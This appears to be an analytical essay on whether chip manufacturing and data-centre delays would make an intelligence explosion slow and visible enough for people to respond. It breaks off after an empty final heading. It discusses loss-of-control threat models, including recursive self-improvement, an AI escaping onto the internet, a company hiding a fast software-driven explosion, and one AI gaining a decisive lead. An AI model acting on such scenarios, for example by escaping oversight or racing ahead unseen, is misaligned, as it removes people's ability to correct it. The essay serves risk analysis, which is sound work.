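# Hardware limits on an intelligence explosion, and whether people would have time to notice and respond

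## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The process behind it is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. The idea dates from the 1960s. It matters to debates about losing control of AI because a sudden explosion might leave people no time to correct a mistake.

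A common reply is that an explosion could not be sudden. AI runs on computer chips. To become far more capable it would need better chips, or many more of them, and both take years to arrive. People would therefore see the explosion coming and could step in. Put like that, the reply sounds like a single observation about chips, but it rests on four premises:

1. Hardware improves slowly.
2. An explosion must go through hardware, because AI cannot get far by improving only the programs that run on existing chips.
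3. People would notice an explosion while it was under way.
4. Noticing it would leave them time to act.

If hardware improves slowly and an explosion must go through hardware, the explosion is slow. If people also notice it, they know about it before it has finished. The last premise is needed to conclude that they can do anything about it. This conclusion requires all four premises, but any three of them still support a weaker conclusion.

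If chips could improve quickly, perhaps because AI systems became very good at designing them, an explosion would still have to pass through chip designers, factories and data centres. Outsiders would know where to look, but they could no longer count on having years to respond. If software alone could drive an explosion, slow hardware would not delay its start. It might still limit how far the explosion went, since AI that had got all it could out of existing chips would have to wait for new ones. That pause would come after the first large jump in ability, so how reassuring it is depends on the size of the jump.

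An intelligence explosion could take years and still give outsiders no time to respond if they didn't notice it. A company might keep its best systems in-house, or each year's gains might look like ordinary progress. In that case, only the company's own staff would have had time. People might also notice the explosion but be unable to act soon enough to stop it. Two years is a long time for a software project but a short time for an international treaty, so whether an explosion is slow enough depends on how long the response takes.

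Four premises that each look likely can still lead to a doubtful conclusion. A reader who gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance. Sceptics about AI risk often make this point against arguments that AI is dangerous. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments, report the view that catastrophe depends on a series of conditions, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". They reject this view because AI can already do harm. The hardware argument also depends on a series of conditions, but it concludes that people would be safe. A false premise in it would not prove danger, however, because software research might stall for reasons unrelated to chips, and people would then still have time to notice and respond.

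### What Good's argument leaves open

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, opens its discussion with this passage.

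Good did not specify whether a new machine would have faster circuits or run a better program on the same circuits. He also gave no durations, and the passage does not rule out a decade between one machine and the next. In the hardware argument, the chip is what improves, and the interval is the time it takes to produce a new one.

### Software, compute and the three loops

In this debate, *software* means everything that makes AI better on the same chips: algorithms, training methods, data, and ways of using a trained model. Similarly, an update can make a phone take sharper pictures with the same camera.

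*Compute* is the computing work available for training, running or testing AI. Researchers count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An animation studio that buys a second identical computer doubles its compute and can draw twice as many frames in a night.

*Effective compute* multiplies the two together:

effective compute = compute × efficiency of the software

If the studio buys the second computer and also switches to a program that draws each frame with half the arithmetic, it gets four times as many frames. Its effective compute has quadrupled, with one doubling from hardware and the other from software. Effective compute puts both kinds of improvement on one scale. An AI developer with a fixed stock of chips can still increase its effective compute through better software, and the question is by how much.

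Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could increase it. In the *software loop*, AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays the same. A small, partly automated part of such a loop is a programmer at an AI company using a coding assistant to write the training code for the next assistant. The full version would automate all the research and engineering at a leading AI company.

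In the *chip technology loop*, AI designs better chips, which run better AI. Chip engineers already design new processors on computers that contain the previous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long defended the possibility of a very fast explosion, discussed this example in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He was answering the claim that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is "already recursive". He asked how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they were restricted to computers from 1998, or speed up if they were given sealed ones from 2018. A loop can still be weak if most of the work depends on people whose abilities stay the same.

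In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots build more chip factories, known as fabs, and the fabs make more chips. This loop needs machinery as well as thought. A factory where robot arms assemble more robot arms is a familiar example of a similar loop. In Forethought's full version, robots do everything from mining the raw materials to running the finished fab.

The loops run at different speeds. Forethought puts the main delay at about three months for software (the time to train a leading model), many months for chip technology and years for chip production. It also expects AI to automate the three in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the data they need from their own operations. Chip research relies on physical experiments and on skills that specialists pass on to apprentices. Chip production depends on robotics, where progress has been slower.

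The second premise, then, is that the software loop is too weak to produce an explosion by itself. On a weaker reading, an explosion would also need better chip designs, but existing fabs could make the new chips, in some cases without being refitted. On a stronger reading, it would need more fabs and would have to wait for them to be built. People who make the argument tend to base their estimates of a delay lasting years on the time needed to build fabs, and those estimates do not necessarily apply if only new chip designs are needed.

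### Who has made the argument

An early version of the argument appears in an online forum exchange about "foom", the most abrupt kind of intelligence explosion. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a later essay critical of the idea, defines foom as a rise from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours. In the forum exchange, a sceptic argued that the process would be slow because people would still be needed to make new processors: "It's not a FOOM if it takes years between improvements". The sceptic added that designing an automated chip factory would not be enough, because somebody would also have to build it, and the robots for that did not exist.

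The reply was that early improvements would probably all be in software, and that hardware could wait until the system was clever enough to make the hardware problem easy. The sceptical side answered with the second premise, that a program eventually gets everything it can from its machine, and that well before then, further improvements become too hard for the machine to find. Neither side had measurements. The sceptic had also added a different source of safety, that the rest of the world would be improving during those years. That claim is about whether one system could get far ahead, and it could be true even if nobody noticed anything.

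John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, is sometimes counted among those who make the hardware argument. In his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said "I do not believe in fast takeoffs". A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. He argued that the first human-level AI would probably need thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and that nobody can simply rent hundreds of such clusters. Data centres also take years to build. A program written for one particular arrangement of chips would not run well elsewhere, and if it spread itself across a million phones, it might run at a thousandth of the speed. There is also a limit to how fast even a perfect hacker can open network connections.

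Nearly all of Carmack's argument concerns copying and spreading. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could escape onto the internet and take over the world in an instant, and his points against that are strong. He did not claim that AI must obtain better chips to improve itself. His points hardly apply to an AI that rewrites its own training methods inside the data centre where it already runs, because it would not need to escape or use a second data centre.

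Carmack accepted something like the last two premises. He expected visible "signs of life", such as a system that could learn like a toddler with a learning disability, and thought discussions of safety should start then. "I think we actually will have time to have these debates", he told Fridman. He acknowledged the worry that societies reach agreement slowly and need a head start, and said it might be right.

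George Hotz, a programmer and entrepreneur, comes closer to the full argument. He debated Yudkowsky in August 2023 and wrote up his position the next day in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), predicting that the rise of thinking machines would be "slow and predictable". He estimated that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of compute (a zettaflop is 10²¹ operations a second) and that all the world's people had the equivalent of 160,000. Machines would need about 16 doublings to close that 80,000-fold gap. The world was adding about 0.5 zettaflops a year, which he took to mean a doubling every four years, so 16 doublings would take 64 years. If his figures are instead read as compound growth of 25% a year, the doubling time is nearer three years and the total is about 50 years, which does not change his conclusion much.

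The weak point in Hotz's forecast is that it sets software aside. He was unsure whether the machines or the people worked together more effectively, and decided to "consider that a wash", which leaves out the possibility that machines come to do more with each operation. In terms of effective compute, a tenfold gain in software efficiency equals 3.3 of his doublings, or 13 years. A thousandfold gain removes about 40 of the 64 years. Hotz states the first premise openly, but his forecast depends on the second, which he doesn't argue for. It also measures the wrong thing for some dangers, since a single well-equipped AI project might cause serious trouble long before the world's machines matched all of humanity.

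In the debate, Hotz kept returning to dates because a date would tell people when to shut the machines down. Yudkowsky answered that AI would need only a large enough lead over people, however quickly or slowly it gained that lead. On that view, a correct argument about speed would not settle much unless people used the time they had well.

### Impossible, slow and visible

People who argue about hardware limits often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that an intelligence explosion is impossible, that it would be slow, and that it would be visible.

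*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay that doubts the idea, leans towards the first. Its broadest argument is that no recursive process in the Earth's history has run completely out of control, because every one has met some limit. The essay allows that AI could be the exception. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a process can go a long way before it meets its limit. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, stops by itself, but only after the bomb has exploded. The Earth's history is also a biased sample, because we could only study it if the planet had survived.

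People who agree that an explosion would be "slow" may disagree about its length by a factor of a thousand. Forethought expects feedback loops to take time and thinks an extremely sudden explosion unlikely, yet its shortest loop takes about three months. According to a summary in the discussion of *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives a median of 2.9 years for AI to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them, with an 80 percent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. That is very slow compared with a foom lasting hours, but Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call even ten or twenty years short in practical terms, given how many parts of society would have to adapt. Showing that an explosion cannot happen overnight therefore doesn't resolve most of the disagreement.

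An explosion's speed may also change along the way. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* expected software alone to yield a gain of one to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before the need for slow, expensive hardware blocked further progress. The commenter's central case was a hundredfold gain in 6 to 12 months. The commenter also expected the first few generations to take a few months each and to bring less than a doubling each. A hundredfold gain is nearly seven doublings, so later generations would have to come faster. In this scenario, hardware does stop the explosion, but only after up to a year of very rapid change.

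Forethought describes the opposite scenario, in which progress speeds up over time. Advances in software and chip design are not enough to drive an explosion, so AI has to automate chip production too. Progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and accelerates until effective compute doubles in months or less. An observer in the early years would think the hardware argument had been confirmed, and could badly underestimate later progress.

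An explosion's visibility is also separate from its speed. New fabs and data centres are hard to hide, so a slow explosion through hardware would probably be visible too. A software explosion could happen in existing buildings that look the same from outside throughout. But a company could publish every step of a fast explosion, and a slow one could advance through internal systems that outsiders never see. Hotz uses the phrase "slow and predictable", but his figures for the growth of the world's compute support only "slow".

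## How quickly chips and computing capacity can be improved

The first premise, that hardware improves slowly, could mean either that a better chip takes a long time to get from an idea to a working data centre, or that the world's stock of compute grows only a little each year. Compute can grow quickly even if each new chip takes years to arrive, just as a distillery that ages its whisky for ten years can double its sales every year if it was doubling the number of barrels it filled a decade earlier. The delay still matters a great deal for a feedback loop, because AI cannot run on a better chip until somebody has made it.

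Hardware gains usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give this delay as one reason to look at software first in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The length of the delay depends on which steps an improvement has to go through.

### From a design to a first chip

Chip engineers begin with an architecture, the broad plan of a chip's parts and how they connect. They then write the plan as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what each part of the circuit does in each clock cycle. Physical designers turn that code into a layout of transistors and wires. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out.

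OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a recent example of how long these steps take. OpenAI designed it with the chip company Broadcom to run trained models. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that the project took less than 20 months from the first architecture to the first chip, including nine months from the first RTL code to tape-out. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *This is how AI should be used* that the older norm was 18 months to two years. When OpenAI announced the chip in June 2026, it credited its own models with speeding up the work.

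AI helped most with the parts of OpenAI's chip design that resemble programming. Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* (2026) reports that AI sped up the writing of the chip's code, while the physical design still depended largely on Broadcom and on human engineers. AI did help somewhat with the layout. According to Infobae, OpenAI told a chip conference that AI-guided optimisation had made some of the matrix-multiplication units 10 percent smaller than a version optimised by people. By the end of the project, OpenAI's newest models were close to operating some design tools on their own.

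The claim that AI halved design time rests on OpenAI's own comparison, and nobody tested it by designing the same chip without AI. The team averaged fewer than 100 people, and a small group of experts with no older design to preserve might have been quick even without AI. The claim is still plausible, because most of the work between RTL and tape-out happens on computers.

After tape-out, the factory makes a first batch. TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC* (2025), which relays a Reuters report, puts the time for this at about six months and the cost at tens of millions of dollars. Customers can pay extra for faster production. If the chip doesn't work, the engineers must find the fault and start the process again. They may also revise a chip that does work. The second version of Jalapeño reportedly delivers up to 25 percent more performance per watt than the first, but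 it required another manufacturing run.

The same report predicted that OpenAI would tape out a chip for training models in the first half of 2025. The first Jalapeño chips, which are for running models, came back from the factory in May 2026. Either the plan changed or the project slipped by several months.

Once the chips arrived, OpenAI's engineers used internal models to write and tune software for them. Infobae reports that one test program went from 0.31 percent of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94 percent in about 40 hours. The starting point was close to zero, so the size of the gain means little. The time taken matters more, because 40 hours is very short next to the months spent in the factory.

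### Volume production and data centres

Even after a chip works, making enough of them to increase compute substantially takes a long time. In *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021), Yinug explains why factories can't quickly increase their output. Factories make chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Processing a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Machines lay down thin films, print patterns on them and etch parts of them away in as many as 1,400 steps, which works out to ten a day over 20 weeks.

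Assembly, testing and packaging can add another six weeks, so an order may take 26 weeks in all. For a new product, raising production volume and the share of chips that work takes around 24 weeks.

An AI chip's package contains memory as well as a processor. The Jalapeño chip, for example, can use 232 gigabytes of memory. A processor does much less work when it has to wait for data from slower memory. Memory chips come from separate production lines, so doubling processor output doesn't double the number of finished AI chips unless memory makers keep up. Memory was in short supply in late 2026. Better processor designs do little to relieve such a shortage unless they need less memory.

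The finished chips then need a building, cooling and electricity. A company with an empty hall and a power connection can install them fairly quickly, but Chan and colleagues say that construction projects such as very large new sites take years. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI plans to deploy Jalapeño on the scale of gigawatts, over several generations of the chip. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A company that wants that much power has to secure a grid connection or install its own generators before it can use the additional chips.

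### Building a fab

All of these durations assume that a fab has room for the order. If it doesn't, somebody has to expand it or build another. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, just under two years, from the start of construction to the start of production. Permits and other preparation add to that, and VerWey gives two to four years as the typical total. In an online forum post, an engineer who develops AI systems for a chip factory gives the same range and estimates that a cutting-edge fab costs 10 to 25 billion dollars.

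According to VerWey, the building accounts for only 20 to 40 percent of the investment, and machinery for much of the rest. The most advanced fabs need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs about 300 million dollars and travels in 40 freight containers. The factory engineer puts the wait for one at 12 to 18 months, which can overlap with construction. Getting a leading-edge process to produce enough working chips has then taken another one to two years.

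Some of the time it takes to build a fab depends on organisation rather than physical limits. Japan averaged 584 days per fab and Southeast Asia 781. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. More complicated fabs may explain part of the increase, but Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, averaged 642 days in the 2010s. A country that badly wanted fabs could probably build them faster than the United States has.

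These differences are small compared with the speed-ups people imagine in an intelligence explosion. Japan's average is 14 percent below the world's. VerWey's figures leave out extensions to existing fabs, which may be quicker to build and are common at companies such as TSMC and Samsung.

### What faster thinking can shorten

Most steps combine work that AI could do faster with work that has to happen in a factory or on a building site.

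| Step | Duration | What faster thinking could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL code to tape-out | 9 months for Jalapeño, 18 to 24 under the older norm (Tom's Hardware) | Nearly all of it | Computer time for checking the design |
| First chips | About 6 months (TechNode) | Finding faults, avoiding a second attempt | Processing the wafers |
| Volume production of wafers | 12 to 20 weeks (Yinug) | Scheduling, analysis of defects | Up to 1,400 physical steps |
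| Assembly, testing and packaging | Up to 6 weeks (Yinug) | Planning of tests | Assembly, supply of memory |
| Large new data centre | Years (Chan and colleagues) | Planning, choice of site | Construction, power |
| New fab | 2 to 4 years (VerWey) | Planning, permit applications | Construction, machinery, test production |

A made-up example shows how much the physical part matters. Suppose a new generation of hardware takes 36 months, of which 12 are thinking and 24 are physical work. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the 12 months become 1.2:

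1.2 + 24 = 25.2 months

36 ÷ 25.2 ≈ 1.43

If a process takes 12 months of thinking and 24 months of physical work, thinking ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.43 times faster. Even instant thinking would make it only 1.5 times faster, because the 24 months of physical work would remain. The part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

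The possible speedup depends heavily on how much of the work is physical. Making a new design in an existing fab involves a larger share of thinking than building a new fab. Under the older norm, design takes 18 to 24 months and the first batch takes six, for a total of 24 to 30 months. With nine months of design, the total is 15 months, which is 1.6 to 2 times faster. If design took no time, the first chips would arrive in six months, four to five times faster than under the older norm. Building a new fab could be sped up far less, because most of the work is construction, installing machines and running test wafers.

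The example also assumes that each generation brings the same improvement as before. Designers with more thinking time might try many more designs before tape-out and end up with a better chip. If a generation normally doubles performance but the extra thinking time lets designers quadruple it, performance doubles twice in 25.2 months instead of once in 36. Progress is then almost three times as fast, even though every generation still takes more than two years.

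### Would AI speed up the factories?

A factory engineer has argued in detail that AI would not speed up the growth of chip manufacturing by much. The engineer imagines an AI that does all office and computer work at ten times human speed. An industry forecast has leading-edge capacity growing by 14 percent a year, and the engineer thinks the AI would raise that to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots also arrived. At 18.2 percent a year, capacity would double in 4.1 years, compared with 5.3 years at 14 percent.

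Much of the engineer's argument concerns defects. A change at step 50 can cause a fault at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day. Nobody can simulate these interactions well enough to replace test wafers, each of which can take months. An AI might analyse the results in seconds, but it would still have to wait for the next batch. The engineer also doubts that ASML could expand quickly, because its suppliers have to grind optics and assemble precise parts. Building a fab takes 18 to 38 months, depending on the country, and better planning might save three to six months.

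The engineer thinks robots would add little, because modern fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repairs. A fab would also test a robot for months before relying on it, because fitting the wrong seal in an expensive machine could cause enormous losses.

The engineer's account of the obstacles is more convincing than the forecast, which the engineer admits is a guess. The forecast also covers a period in which a large change is almost impossible, because a fab started today will produce few chips in the next two to three years, however good the AI that planned it. The chip production loop would have a larger effect later, once robots were building fabs and the machines that go into them.

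Factory capacity is also a poor measure of compute. Over the past decade, the performance of GPUs in AI training has risen faster than Moore's Law, which is a doubling about every two years, or 41 percent a year. If the compute from each wafer grew by 41 percent a year and the number of wafers by 14 percent, total compute would grow by 61 percent a year (1.41 × 1.14 ≈ 1.61). AI companies can also buy wafers that would otherwise have become phone chips. For both reasons, the installed compute for AI has been growing much faster than the capacity of the factories that supply it, and Hotz's figure of about 25 percent a year for all the world's machines is a poor guide to its growth.

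Some of the gain in computing capacity per wafer comes from finer manufacturing processes, which need new equipment. The rest comes from better design, such as circuits specialised for neural network arithmetic, and AI could speed up design work without waiting for a new fab. But a better design improves only the chips made afterwards, and older chips still make up most of the stock for some time.

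Manufacturing times may also be less fixed than they look. TechNode reports that customers can pay a premium to get their first batch sooner. This presumably moves their wafers up the queue, since paying more can't make a chemical reaction run faster. A government or company that gave AI chips priority everywhere could save some time in the same way, but this would delay other customers' orders, so it couldn't speed up every order at once.

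The hardest disagreement is over AI that is far more capable than human experts, not just faster. The engineer would reconsider if AI could predict defects without test wafers, help ASML triple its output within two years, or find another way to print very fine patterns, but sees no plausible route to any of these. Experience in today's fabs is good evidence of what today's methods allow, but weaker evidence of what a much better scientist might discover. Even so, a new way to print chips would require new machines, which somebody would have to build, test and install. The first premise is therefore strongest for factories over the next few years, weaker for chip design, and weaker still over a decade or more.

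### A slower explosion through hardware

Forethought expects hardware to be capable of an explosion too. It estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research has produced about five doublings of compute per dollar, or roughly a 32-fold gain. This is compatible with a finding, cited by Chan and colleagues, that computer hardware has needed many more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. Had the number of researchers stayed constant, each doubling of cumulative research would have taken longer than the one before, and progress would have slowed.

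If AI did all hardware research, the workforce could grow along with the compute. Suppose a 32-fold gain in compute per dollar let companies run 32 times as many AI researchers for the same money. The next doubling of total research would take twice as much work as the last one, but the larger workforce would finish it in a sixteenth of the time.

This calculation ignores the delay before a better design adds any researchers, since a fab must first make the chips and a data centre must switch them on. For the chip technology loop, Forethought's estimate of many months fits the Jalapeño figures, which come to about 15 months from RTL code to first chips and up to six more for a volume order. The loop could therefore bring a very large gain with each generation without being able to bring one every week. The chip production loop has a delay of years, which is consistent with VerWey's construction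 times.

Forethought estimates a chance of about 65 percent that the chip technology loop accelerates, and about 80 percent that the chip production loop does. The production loop is slower, but a loop that takes years to complete can still speed up with each cycle. Its estimate is higher partly because production depends less on new ideas. Twice as many fabs, with twice as many machines and robots, should make roughly twice as many chips, and modest improvements in technology could then turn steady growth into accelerating growth.

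Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude before it reached physical limits, and that chip production could add about five more. The improvement in technology would be a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings. If each doubling of cumulative research doubled compute per dollar five times, reaching the limits would take four doublings, bringing total hardware research to 16 times what has been done so far. That looks too low, because returns would probably fall as chips approached the limits. But even half of the 20 doublings would multiply compute per dollar by about a thousand.

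Hardware research might begin to contribute before much of it is automated. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research that speed one another up, in an economy that spends part of its growing output on more research. Their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, assumed that software research was fully automated and other fields only 5 percent automated. It reached a singularity, a point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy could reach that point, so the result is better read as a sign of extremely fast growth than as a forecast of a date.

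The simulation is a reason not to treat the loops as entirely separate. Better software could speed up chip design a little, and better chips could run more AI researchers working on software, so each loop could keep going when it would have slowed down alone. An explosion that depended on new hardware would still start later and build up more gradually than one that needed only better software.

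## What AI could gain from computers that already exist

Delays in chip making don't affect the millions of AI chips already in data centres, which developers can load with new programs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rough estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. If somebody wrote software that could do an AI researcher's job, some of these chips could start running it almost at once.

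### Hardware overhang

A *hardware overhang* exists when the world has enough chips to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software for the first one. The research group AI Impacts explains in *Hardware overhang* that one such system would then probably become many very soon. If the software arrives while the necessary hardware is still expensive, the first systems remain rare.

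In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) describe how an overhang could build up. In their scenario, computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time researchers find them, cheap computing power is plentiful, and copies of the AI could soon outnumber people.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the idea a place in a wider account of takeoff speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out his basic equation:

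rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom thought that recalcitrance, a system's resistance to improvement, might be low for hardware, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the guide to a later chapter, he expected a larger hardware overhang to make an explosion faster and leave people less opportunity to respond. A larger overhang would also make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach.

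A participant in the first of these reading-group discussions objected that developers would probably have used up any overhang already. If extra chips are cheap and helpful, a company should have bought them long before its AI reached human level. An overhang is also a one-off gain. Someone replied that an AI's ability to use the extra resources might jump suddenly, but conceded that the jump would then need explaining.

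The objection is largely right about buying chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the world's operating stock was about nine times larger. Even taking every AI chip on Earth would have increased OpenAI's computing power less than tenfold. It could not have rented nearly that many, either. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for capacity. For a leading developer today, most of the possible gain has to come from using its own chips differently.

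### Why an early explosion might be softer

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a forecast by several AI researchers that cheap computers would exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would follow within about twenty years. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised the talk in which he and Shulman questioned the forecast about software. They noted that hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but the intelligence of AI had not grown nearly as much. They suggested that progress might depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another.

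Sandberg asked how much hardware would be available when the first human-level AI arrived. If the software is fairly easy to develop, the AI arrives early and runs on about the largest computer its makers can afford. That leaves little capacity for extra copies, so the explosion can at first grow only as fast as hardware does. If the software is hard to develop, computers keep improving for years after they are powerful enough to run it. Suppose they are powerful enough 20 years before the software is ready, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. When the software is ready, the money that would have run one copy 20 years earlier can run about a thousand.

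Sandberg concluded that it is "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". The longer the software for human-level AI takes to develop, the more chips will already exist to run it. It is therefore hard to be reassured both by slow hardware and by the belief that human-level AI is a long way off.

The argument that an early explosion would be soft assumes that running the first human-level AI takes nearly all the compute its makers have. The weakness of this assumption was less obvious in 2010. With today's methods, the makers first need enough compute to train the AI, which is far more than a single copy needs to run. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three quarters of an English word. If a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in three months, it processes about 1.3 million tokens a second. Training takes roughly three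 times as many operations per token as running the finished model. At the same efficiency, the chips could therefore generate about 3.8 million tokens a second, enough for 380,000 copies producing ten tokens a second each. The size of the model doesn't affect this result, because a larger model increases the compute needed per token for training and running in the same proportion.

So a company that trains its model at the limit of its budget still has an overhang when the training stops. Sandberg's softer explosion remains possible if the first AI to match a human researcher takes a great deal of computing power to run. Current systems often do better when they reason longer or attempt a problem many times. If doing one good researcher's work took as many tokens as a thousand copies generate, those 380,000 copies would do the work of 380 researchers.

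### Counting the copies

A similar calculation can start from 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running a model that needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token. Each stream of ten tokens a second counts as one AI worker.

100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ operations a second

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10⁷ tokens a second

5 × 10⁷ ÷ 10 = 5 million workers

The chip speed is realistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for the H800, a close relative of the H100. But chips fall far short of their peak when they generate text, partly because they spend so much time waiting for data from memory. For one kind of training that generates a lot of text, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak, and in their appendix they use 1 to 10 percent. The 100,000 chips would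 run 500,000 workers at a tenth of peak speed and 50,000 at a hundredth.

Better software further increases the number of workers that existing chips can run. If engineers halve the operations needed per token without making the model worse, the same chips can run a million workers instead of 500,000. A method that only reduces the computation needed for training frees chips for other work but does not let each chip run more workers.

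Ten tokens a second is about seven words, which is faster than people talk, but this rate measures only how much text each of the half a million workers produces, not how good a researcher it is. If a model cannot come up with a certain idea, running 500,000 copies of it may not help. The copies have all learned from the same data, so they are likely to share blind spots and try the same things, whereas human researchers differ in what they know and what they find interesting.

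Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. A company could avoid part of this problem by running fewer, faster AI workers. In the example, 50,000 workers at 100 tokens a second would produce the same amount of text, although chips usually generate text less efficiently when each copy has to run faster. AI workers can also work 168 hours a week, compared with about 40 for a person. Even fast workers must wait for experiments to finish, and those experiments need chips too. The number of workers the chips can run alone doesn't determine how much faster software would improve.

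### Moving chips from customers to research

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, whether owned or rented. The last column below applies the worked example to 5 percent of each developer's chips, running at a tenth of peak speed.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | AI workers on 5 percent of the chips |
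|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 440,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 400,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 300,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 250,000 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 150,000 |

These companies use their chips both to develop models and to run them for customers, which engineers call inference. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research and development the larger share in 2024. The research budget still grew, from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to a projected 9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

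Only a small part of the research budget goes to the long final runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found 12 and 23 percent. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably accounted for a somewhat smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Still, most research compute is not committed to a long run that managers would be reluctant to interrupt.

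Moving chips from customers to AI researchers can be technically simple. If the same model does both jobs, the servers need no new software, and the company just sends them its own requests instead of its customers'. To run a different model, operators stop the old program and load the new one from storage, which should take hours or days. Training is more demanding because it needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and some chips, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, are poorly suited to it.

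If OpenAI's even split still held at the end of 2025, about 870,000 H100-equivalents were serving customers. Switching 100,000 of them to running AI workers would have cut that capacity by about 11 percent. Customers might have had slower service or tighter usage limits, but the product could have stayed online.

The public evidence for such a shift within days is indirect, because Epoch AI's figures compare whole years. Larger shifts have taken months. Third parties estimated that in mid-2025 Meta's chips were split about evenly between advanced AI and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI thinks the share used for advanced AI may since have risen well above half. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own use. Both shifts involved chips that were already running, so neither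 required a new fab.

Money is a stronger obstacle than engineering. Customers pay for much of the hardware, and a company that cut them off would lose revenue and might break contracts. It would be more willing to cut them off if it expected its AI researchers to put it far ahead of its competitors. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company will shift compute away from customers and towards automated research. In that projection, running the AI researchers, even in very large numbers, takes only 5 to 10 percent of the company's compute, while their experiments take 35 percent and generating training data takes 20 percent.

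### Large models and few data centres

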